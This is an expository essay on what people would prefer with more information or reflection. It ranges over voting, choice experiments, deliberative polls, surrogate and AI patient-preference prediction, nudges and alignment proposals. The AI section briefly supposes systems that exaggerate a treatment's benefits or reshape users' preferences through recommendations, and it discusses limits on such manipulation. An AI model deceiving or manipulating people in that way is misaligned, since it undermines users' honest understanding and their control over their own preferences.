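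Political scientists have tried to estimate what voters would choose with more information, without informing anyone. They compare well-informed voters with poorly informed ones who are similar in other ways. Suppose 70% of poorly informed retired teachers voted for the president, but only 55% of well-informed ones did. The researchers would then estimate that a poorly informed retired teacher would have had a 55% chance of voting for the president if she had been better informed.

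Larry Bartels (1996), in *Uninformed Votes*, applied this method to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that full information would have changed an average voter's chance of supporting a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes would have been in opposite directions and cancelled out across the electorate. Even so, sitting presidents did almost five points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost two points better. Scott Althaus (2003), in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, applied a similar method to policy opinions and found that informing everyone would sometimes change which side had the majority.

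"Full information" here means little more than being as well informed as the best-informed people in the survey. The bigger problem is that these people may differ from the rest in ways the researchers haven't measured. If the well-informed teachers follow politics because they already distrust the president, for example, informing the others wouldn't make them vote the same way. And since nobody's mind changed, the method can't show whether the new preferences would last or whether the voters would welcome them.

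### Breaking one's own rules

Leonard Savage once found that his answers to a pair of questions about gambles broke a condition of his own theory of rational choice. He changed one answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Savage had a theory to defend, and in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) wanted to know whether people without one would also revise their answers.

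Their main results come from 110 people, mostly students, at Ohio State University. The experimenters first showed them general rules for choosing between gambles, using coloured circles instead of algebra. One rule was *transitivity*: if you choose black over grey and grey over white, you should choose black over white. Participants could have a choice made for them according to the rule or make it themselves, and they might be paid according to the result. About 85% accepted each sensible rule. Only about 10% accepted rules that required the opposite, such as choosing white over black in the same case, so participants weren't agreeing to whatever they were shown.

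Next, the participants chose between real gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected to tempt people into breaking the rules. One question offered a 20% chance of $10, a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $7. The $7 gamble is clearly worse than the $10 one, yet some people chose the $10 gamble when all three were available and the $6 gamble when the $7 one was missing. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't.

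Finally, the participants saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. For each rule, the table shows how often they took each option, as a percentage of the clashes.

| Rule | Changed the choices to fit | Gave up the rule | Left the clash | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way every time | 79 | 0 | 13 | 8 |
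| Ignore options you would not pick | 78 | 2 | 19 | 2 |
| Transitivity | 66 | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| Ignore a part that two gambles share, even if it is swapped for another | 55 | 0 | 41 | 5 |
| If you prefer A to B, prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B, other things equal | 34 | 16 | 47 | 3 |
| Take the gamble that is more likely to beat any given prize | 29 | 21 | 49 | 1 |
| All six rules (468 clashes) | 47 | 13 | 37 | 3 |
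| The opposite rules (124 clashes) | 20 | 35 | 33 | 11 |

When people resolved a clash between their choices and a sensible rule, they usually kept the rule and changed the choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that the original choices were often mistakes by the participants' own standards. This is better evidence than lecturing people on rationality and then asking whether they agree, because participants accepted the rules before they knew which of their choices would break them.

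More than a third of the clashes remained, though. Some participants may have been tired. In a version of the experiment in which they had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of clashes alone at their first opportunity to revise and 65% at their last. This suggests that it matters when we ask people to reflect, even if the question is the same. The last rule in the main part of the table was the most popular at the start, but people were least likely to change choices that clashed with it. They may not have understood how it applied to the gambles, or they may have thought that a good rule can have exceptions.

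A shorter online experiment with 500 people is less encouraging. It tested the fifth rule in the table, *independence*, and its opposite. When people had accepted independence but made choices that broke it, they changed the choices to fit 31% of the time and gave up the rule 24% of the time. For the opposite rule, they did so 31% and 22% of the time. People were therefore just as ready to change their choices to fit a silly rule they had accepted. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this partly to online participants paying less attention.

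The online group also did puzzles that test whether people think past an obvious but wrong answer. Those who scored below average were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit the independence rule as to give up the rule (36% to 17%). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If good reasoning simply required people to bring their choices into line with the rule, we might expect the opposite. Perhaps people who find a question difficult are glad to use a rule to settle it. One participant said the choices that had broken the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

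### Thinking again about retirement

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, also ask people to reconsider their choices, but without first asking them to accept a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, and described each outcome as the amount the student could spend each year from age 65. Many pairs of questions presented the same investments in different ways. For instance, one question might describe a gamble that leads to another gamble, while the other gives only the overall probabilities.

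If a student's answers to such a pair differed, she saw both together and said whether it made sense to choose the same way in each. She could then change either answer, both or neither. As a check, the researchers also showed students pairs of answers that already agreed, since people may change an answer just because they are asked about it. The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised their original answers 46% of the time when these were inconsistent, but only 1.9% when they were consistent.

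By the end of the second session, these students' inconsistencies between different presentations had fallen from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%. Cases in which they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A had fallen from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students had reconsidered their choices again in the second session, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the first session's improvement had lasted until then. We also can't be sure that 20-year-olds would make the same choices at 60 with their own savings.

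The students became more consistent, but not necessarily more alike. A student who picks the safer investment in one question and the riskier one in a matching question can resolve the inconsistency by choosing either type both times. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in how willing students were to take risks, although their estimates were imprecise. They estimated that the random variation in students' choices fell by 70%. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if each student had a fairly stable attitude to risk that careless answers had obscured.

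One kind of inconsistency didn't decline at all. The students' choices still depended on what might have happened but didn't, which expected utility theory says shouldn't matter. They may not have understood why it shouldn't matter, or they may have cared about it anyway. Someone who retires on $50,000 a year after narrowly missing $100,000 might reasonably feel worse off than someone who never had the chance of more. If people still break a rule after thinking about it several times, that is some reason to wonder whether the rule is right for them.

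### A weekend of discussion

A *deliberative poll* gives people both information and time to reflect. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, then invite them to spend a few days together. The participants read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups with a moderator and question experts from different sides. At the end, they retake the survey.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn, 2021) reports on one of the largest uses of deliberative polling, a method Fishkin devised. In September 2019, more than 500 American voters met near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. A control group answered the same surveys without attending. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many of the questions that had divided them most.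 For example, the share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some expensive proposals, such as a government bond for every newborn child.

About a year later, the participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they did vote. The researchers attribute this to the weekend having made people more engaged in politics. A lasting interest in politics doesn't show that their opinions about immigration lasted too.

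Deliberation can also lead people to agree on how the options are arranged, even if they still disagree about which is best. Suppose a town must choose between low, medium and high spending on parks. If everyone sees the options as lying on a line from low to high, then people whose favourite is low will prefer medium to high, and people whose favourite is high will prefer medium to low. Christian List, Robert Luskin, Fishkin and Iain McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, found that deliberative polls tend to bring people's rankings closer to this pattern, especially on unfamiliar issues and among those who learn the most. This makes it easier for a group to reach a stable majority decision. But it would not help an abbot who needs to know what one monk wants, because a shared arrangement of the options does not determine anyone's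 favourite.

It is also hard to say which part of the weekend changed people's minds. They may have been persuaded by the facts, by an unusually eloquent member of their group, or by finding that people from the other party were pleasant company. Finding this out might correct a false belief about their opponents, but it might also make them reluctant to disagree with them. Participants usually speak very highly of these events, but we can't tell from their praise which explanation is right.

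### Reflecting with a language model

Researchers can now use a language model to guide the reflection. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) wanted to teach AI systems what individual users value, instead of training them on an average of everyone's opinions. They assumed that people facing an unfamiliar question often have to construct their preferences rather than recall them.

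In the first study, 21 people watched a simple computer character pick apples on a grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and said whether the character was behaving respectfully and why. A language model then guessed which features of the behaviour mattered to them and suggested others to consider. For example, someone who cared only whether the character stayed in its own orchard might be asked to consider whether it cleared away rubbish. After about 16 minutes of this, each participant judged the same 50 examples. In the second study, nine people did something similar with dilemmas in which a driverless car must hit one group or another.

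Reflection didn't bring the participants to a common view of respect. Their agreement scored 0.34 for respect and 0.46 for the car, on a scale where 0 is what we would expect by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Between them, participants used twelve features to judge respect, and only one pair used exactly the same set. But nobody judged the 50 examples before the conversation, so we don't know whether the conversation brought people closer together or drove them further apart.

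The model's suggestions did change how some people defined respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and they may well be right, but the change also makes their main result harder to interpret. A system that used the conversations predicted participants' judgements of respect with 68% accuracy, after adjusting for how often each answer occurred, compared with 59% for a system that used only their comments on examples. The natural explanation is that talking helped people express what they already cared about. But participants made these judgements after the conversation, so a record of it would also have helped to predict them if the model had given participants new ideas.

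We could separate these explanations by giving similar groups of people conversations that suggest different features, such as rubbish or sharing. If each group comes to judge respect by the feature it heard about, the conversations are shaping people's views and not just revealing them. We could also ask everyone again a month later, when they may have forgotten the suggestions.

### Why a small step is not full information

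These studies show that people often change their minds when they learn or reflect, and that reflection can make their choices more consistent. They do not establish that people are moving towards what they would want with full information. Benjamin and colleagues assume something similar when they treat reconsidered choices as closer to what people would want after full deliberation and without errors. They cite Railton's account among others, but acknowledge that the assumption could be false.

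Learning only some of the relevant facts can move a person's preference further from the one she would have if she knew them all. Suppose a woman prefers a cottage to a flat by 1 point, and four facts bear on her choice. The first favours the flat by 3 points, and the other three each favour the cottage by 2. After learning the first fact, she prefers the flat by 2 points. After learning all four, she prefers the cottage by 4. Researchers who told her only the first fact would be right to report that information had changed her mind, but wrong to treat her new preference as a guide to her fully informed one. Someone who has read about the running costs of a type of light bulb but has never sat in a room lit by one may be in the same position.

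Even with better experiments of the same kind, it would be hard to tell whether one person would reach the same preference by different routes. Nobody can learn the same facts for the first time twice, so researchers send similar groups of people by different routes and compare the results. The results can match even when the order in which people learn the facts changes many of their choices. Suppose that in each of two groups of 100, 20 people would choose the cottage in either order, 40 would choose it only in the first, and 40 only in the second. If each group learns the facts in a different order, 60 people in each will choose the cottage, even though the order decided the choice for 80. So when two groups of light bulb buyers respond equally to different presentations, this is some evidence that the presentation didn't matter on average, but it doesn't rule out path dependence for any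 particular buyer.

### Being glad afterwards

Asking people whether they are glad they changed their minds gives useful but inconclusive evidence that the change was an improvement. It would be alarming if most of them wished they had never taken part. But the process that changed their preferences can also make them approve of the change, as when a brainwashed person is grateful for his new preferences.

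Someone's approval of a course of reflection is weak evidence that it improved her preferences if she would probably have approved even if it had distorted them. Suppose we think the course is equally likely to improve people's preferences or distort them, and that 90% of people would approve of it afterwards if it improved them. If only 30% would approve of a distorting course, one person's approval should raise our credence that the course improves preferences from 0.5 to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. But if 85% would approve of a distorting course, her approval should raise our credence only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85), or about 0.51. Asking hundreds of people doesn't solve this problem if we don't know whether 30% or 85% would approve of a distorting course.

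Approval given in advance avoids part of this difficulty. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people chose their rules before anyone showed them the clashes, so seeing the clashes couldn't have caused them to accept the rules. But some people accepted rules they would probably have rejected if they had understood them. People also can't approve in advance of a discovery they can't yet imagine.

Before spending his summer in the garden, the monk could tell the abbot what would make him distrust his own change of mind. He might say that he shouldn't be believed if he comes back exhausted, or if he has spent the whole summer with one gardener who hates monasteries. If neither happens and he still wants to leave when winter comes, the abbot has better reason to take the wish seriously than if the monk had only told him in August that he had never been happier.

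## How can anyone act on preferences that nobody has yet formed?

The monk can come back from the garden and say what he wants, but doctors often have to act on the wishes of people who will never again be able to express them. Governments choose for millions of people they can't interview, and AI developers have to decide how a system should treat users whose wishes it may help to form. In each case we can ask which improvements to a person the decision-maker has in mind, who estimates what the improved person would want, and how anyone would notice a mistake.

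### Deciding for a patient

At least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves, according to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*. If the patient has left an advance directive, a written statement of the treatment she would want, doctors should follow it. Otherwise a relative usually acts as her *surrogate*. Under the *substituted judgement* standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. If he knows too little to do this, he should choose whatever is best for her.

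*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question, about what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she could, and a moral claim, that others should act on the answer. Restoring her ability to decide can also change those circumstances, since a woman who could decide whether to go on being fed through a tube would probably not need the tube. We therefore have to imagine a competent version of her choosing for the incapacitated one, much as Railton's adviser does. The standard doesn't specify whether this adviser knows what it is like to have the illness, which may affect her answer.

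Most research on surrogates uses imaginary cases. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers described a scenario, such as a long coma after a stroke, asked the patient which treatments she would want, and asked the surrogate to guess her answers. Surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

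A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found similar accuracy, with a median of 71%, but two small studies it includes suggest that conversation can help. In one, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences with her guessed them more accurately. In the other, surrogates' guesses improved after they listened to the patient talk about her values.

Some surrogates may be basing their guesses on their own wishes. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019), 153 people in relationships predicted that their partners would make much the same decisions about end-of-life treatment as they would themselves. Other surrogates aren't trying to guess what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study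 in which 78% of surrogates, mainly white and educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

Even the percentages can mislead. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. Their surrogates guessed correctly in 192 cases, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who guessed "yes" every time would have been right 97.5% of the time. A statistic called *kappa* allows for this by comparing the actual agreement with what we would expect by chance. Here 97.5% of patients said yes and 97.5% of surrogates guessed yes, so the expected agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951:

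> kappa = (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

This is little better than chance, which would give 0. In another scenario, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

These studies also compare the surrogate's answer with what the patient says now about a coma she can barely imagine. Suppose she asks for resuscitation because television has led her to overestimate how often it works. A surrogate who correctly works out that she would refuse if she knew the real odds will be marked wrong. So the studies can show that surrogates misjudge patients' actual preferences, but they don't measure how well anyone estimates idealised ones.

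### Asking a computer instead

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, examined whether a statistical rule could replace the surrogate's guess. Their rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and doesn't want it otherwise. When tested on scenarios from the earlier studies, the rule matched patients' answers 78.5% of the time, compared with 78.4% for surrogates, even though it used no information about the individual patients. Both figures are probably too high, because the scenarios with enough data to use were mostly easy ones.

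Annette Rid and David Wendler developed this idea into the *patient preference predictor*. They proposed surveying many people about imaginary medical decisions, seeing how their answers vary with characteristics such as age and religion, and using the results to predict what a particular patient would want. Critics object that this relies on the wrong kind of evidence. If 90% of people like a patient would refuse treatment, the prediction that she would refuse may well be right, but it isn't based on her own reasons or values.

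In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues hope to meet this objection with a language model further trained on the patient's own emails, medical records and questionnaire answers. They describe S, a married woman of 26 who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population survey might suggest that most young women like her would want it to stop, but her own writing might suggest that she would want it to continue. The model could also estimate how much say she would want her family to have.

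Nobody had fully built and tested this version when Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues replied to their critics in 2026. Their reply, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cites a simpler prototype that predicted people's preferences with up to 70.6% accuracy. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), which presents the prototype, used survey data from 1,811 Swiss participants rather than emails. Its developers say it does at least as well as surrogates typically do in other studies. But those studies asked different people different questions, and the stroke scenarios show that 70% accuracy may be impressive for one question and worse than a blind guess for another.

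Some critics worry that the model would fall back on the majority opinions in its original training data, which Earp and colleagues regard as a technical problem that researchers can test for. Others point out that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that people also try to make a good impression when they discuss their wishes with a doctor. Another objection is that a model can't understand a patient's reasons, but they reply that it could still find them. For example, it might find an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to live like his friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. His family could then consider how much weight to give a remark he made in distress more than thirty years ago.

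The objection that nobody can check the prediction is harder to answer. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, we can't ask her. If she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues accept this, but say that it applies equally to human surrogates. They suggest comparing predictors on imaginary scenarios and studying people who are about to lose capacity. This seems a reasonable way to choose between a relative and a computer, though a predictor could score higher by reproducing patients' misconceptions more accurately.

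In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a predictor. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decide according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Anyone who holds that view will treat the prediction as advice at most.

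### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue that governments and employers should steer people towards choices that make them better off, "as judged by themselves", while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They think people often choose worse than they would if they had complete information, paid full attention, reasoned without limit and had perfect self-control. These conditions are nearly as demanding as those in Railton's account, but here an official has to estimate what people would choose under them.

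Pensions are the best-known application. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan unless they opted out. Far more joined than before. Many kept the 3% contribution rate the company had set, although few earlier employees had chosen that rate. If the company had set it at 6%, many would presumably have kept that instead, so it is hard to say which rate they judged better for themselves.

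In a 2018 paper, Sunstein wrote that some nudges help people get what they already clearly want, as a satnav does, and others help with a self-control problem that people admit to having. But sometimes people would be content with the results of several different nudges, or would come to prefer whichever one they got. He accepts that in those cases the phrase "as judged by themselves" doesn't pick out a single policy. Robert Sugden, a critic of the inner rational agent, doubts that people generally have the settled judgements that the phrase seems to require.

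Economists can try to correct people's preferences by discarding choices made while misinformed or addicted. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that a list of preferences doesn't specify what counts as full information or which conditions disqualify a choice. Deciding this requires a view about what is good for people, and the official who supplies that view may not notice that it is his own.

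Opt-outs don't reliably show when automatic enrolment was a mistake, because the inertia that makes it effective also keeps people in plans that don't suit them. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi (2004) devised a scheme that gives clearer evidence, because employees have to agree to join. They promise to save part of their future pay rises, and can withdraw at any time. At the first company to try it, 78% of those offered the scheme joined, and 80% of these stayed through four pay rises. Inertia can't explain why so many joined, though it may explain why most of them stayed.

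### When both sides expect to win

Policymakers seem to have a stronger basis for acting when everyone affected wants the same thing. According to the *Pareto principle*, if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004) test the principle with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning.

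Suppose that each man's utility is 10 for winning, −50 for losing and 0 for calling off the duel, and that each has a credence of 0.9 that he will win. For each of them, the expected utility of fighting is

> (0.9 × 10) + (0.1 × −50) = 9 − 5 = 4

Both men want to fight, but they can't both be right about their chances. Each would fight only if his credence in winning were above 5/6, and if one man has a chance of 5/6, the other has a chance of only 1/6. Philippe Mongin calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*. It can also arise without a contest. Suppose a shopkeeper supports a new road because she wants visitors and expects it to bring them. Her neighbour supports it because he wants peace and quiet and expects it to take the traffic elsewhere. They agree about the road only because they differ both in what they want and in what they expect it to do.

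Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that society should be bound by unanimous preferences only when people agree about the relevant probabilities. They prove that society's utilities are then a weighted sum of everyone's utilities, and its credences a weighted average of everyone's credences. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014), Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler keep more of the original principle. They still require that everyone involved prefers the change, but add that everyone must also prefer it under at least one shared set of credences, which need not be shown to be correct.

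The table compares this test with giving everyone full information about how things will turn out. In every case, both people want to go ahead.

| Agreement | Could shared credences support it? | Would both still agree if they knew the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Two men fight a duel | Yes for neither pair of credences above 5/6; so no | No |
| Shopkeeper and neighbour support the road | No | No |
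| A farmer insures her barn against fire | Yes | No |
| Two friends share a bottle of petrol that both think is gin | Yes | No |
| One friend swaps a coat for the other's boots | Yes | Yes |

The barn example shows why it can be a mistake to idealise preferences by assuming full information. If both sides knew that the barn wouldn't burn down, the farmer wouldn't pay for insurance, and if both knew that it would, the insurer wouldn't sell her a policy. Yet insurance makes sense when neither side knows. The no-betting test allows it, because both sides can agree that a fire is unlikely and still gain. But the test also allows the friends to drink the petrol, because it doesn't catch mistakes that everyone involved shares.

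It also requires us to separate people's beliefs from their wishes, which choices alone may not let us do. Suppose each duellist thinks his chances are even, but gives winning a utility of 18 and losing only −10. The expected utility of fighting is (0.5 × 18) + (0.5 × −10) = 4, as before. A shared credence of 0.5 now supports the duel, so the duel passes. To find out whether the duellists are overconfident or just care more about honour than about dying, somebody would have to ask them.

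### What an AI system should aim at

Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that people's present preferences are a poor target, but they don't want developers to wait until the problem of extrapolation is solved. They propose a minimum standard that every system should meet whatever its users prefer. The system should pursue competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, while being accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond this standard, it can adapt to different people's values.

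This is attractive because we can check much of it today. Developers can compare a system's forecasts with what happens, and test whether its stated confidence changes when someone rewords a question. Kazeev and Phan also point out that "if we knew more, thought faster" already presupposes accuracy and competence. It doesn't presuppose honesty, because idealised people might approve of some lies told out of kindness. A system might find, for instance, that exaggerating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it. The floor forbids the exaggeration even if the patients would be grateful for it.

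However, Kazeev and Phan still rely partly on idealised preferences, because they defend the floor partly as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. The floor also gives the least guidance when a person's aims are unsettled. Kazeev and Phan would judge competence by the user's own goal, but the monk doesn't yet have a goal when he asks a system whether to leave the monastery. The system can avoid lying to him and give him accurate facts about gardening, but it must still decide which facts to mention first.

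Edelman and colleagues want systems to represent more than a ranking of options. If a man puts his career before his friends, his ranking is the same whether he is ambitious or under pressure from his family. Their *thick models of value* would record why something matters to a person, and separate values from cravings and passing fashions. If a user asked for help with her health, a system with such a model might establish that she cares about vitality and joy rather than living as long as possible. This seems closer to how a friend would help her. But someone must also decide what can count as a value, and Edelman and colleagues find much the same difficulty in economists' repaired preferences. They acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

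Both proposals have to deal with systems that may change the people they are meant to serve. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) mention a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan after a weekend of YouTube recommendations. The recommendations may have been a waste of his time if we judge them by what he wanted on Friday, but they were a great success if we judge them by what he wants on Sunday.

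Kanwal and Tran would allow a system to influence people's preferences within limits. One limit, *reflective endorsement*, is that the person, looking back with his final preferences, shouldn't wish that things had gone differently in some readily available way. The obsessed fan would probably pass this test, for the same reason that a brainwashed man may be glad of his brainwashing. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits, including one on manipulation, but those limits need a standard that doesn't come from the fan's final preferences.

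A much stricter rule, from Micah Carroll and colleagues, permits a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. This would rule out almost any advice to the monk, since advice that helps him if he becomes a gardener may disappoint him if he becomes a cook. Doing nothing would also affect what he does, because he will probably stay where he is if nobody tells him about life outside.

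Anthropic's constitution for its Claude AI models, published in January 2026, gives weight to whether people would endorse their reliance on the system on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, whereas a student might. Estimating this takes much less extrapolation than Yudkowsky's proposal, and the user can correct the estimate by saying that she wants to learn. But the system makes the estimate during the conversation, and a user who is becoming too dependent may be the least likely to complain.

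*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised from goals that someone else has set for her. Under its proposal, some people could choose a system that simply follows instructions, and others could choose one that holds them to their longer-term aims. This leaves the choice of system to the actual person, who may choose badly. The proposal comes from individual researchers, including some at several AI companies, and is not their employers' policy.

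### What to do when the estimate may be wrong

The most cautious approach is to correct only clear factual mistakes. Suppose a woman refuses any use of a ventilator in her directive because she watched her uncle spend his last months on one. She now needs a ventilator for two days after an operation and will almost certainly recover. Her doctors can suspect that she was thinking of a different situation without having a theory of her ideal self. But correcting facts wouldn't help S's family, who may agree entirely about her condition and still disagree about what she would want.

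Doctors can also prefer decisions they can reverse. They can start a treatment, review it after a week and then stop, but they can't undo a death. This preference is usually wise, but it favours treatment, and for someone who would have hated being kept alive like S, every extra week is part of the harm. Pension defaults are only partly reversible. An employee can change her contribution rate in five minutes, but if she notices at sixty that it was too low, she can't go back and save more over the previous thirty years.

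Asking people again later works best before the decision has changed them too much. An employee who agreed to save part of her pay rises can say after the first one whether she misses the money. A patient who recovers can say whether she is glad that doctors treated her, though her answer is better evidence about what she wants next time than about what she wanted before. Doctors can't use this method for a patient who won't recover.

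Letting the person overrule the estimate is the best protection against other people's mistakes, if she can do it. Patients like S can't, but most people could have done so earlier. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion from two of their commentators, Ballantyne and Style, that a predictor could draft an advance directive for someone who is still well, and she could then approve or change it. Her changes would reveal errors while there was still time to correct them. But she might sign the draft unchanged, as the new employees kept their 3%. Her doctor could reduce that risk by asking for her own answers before showing her the draft, and then discussing any differences with her.
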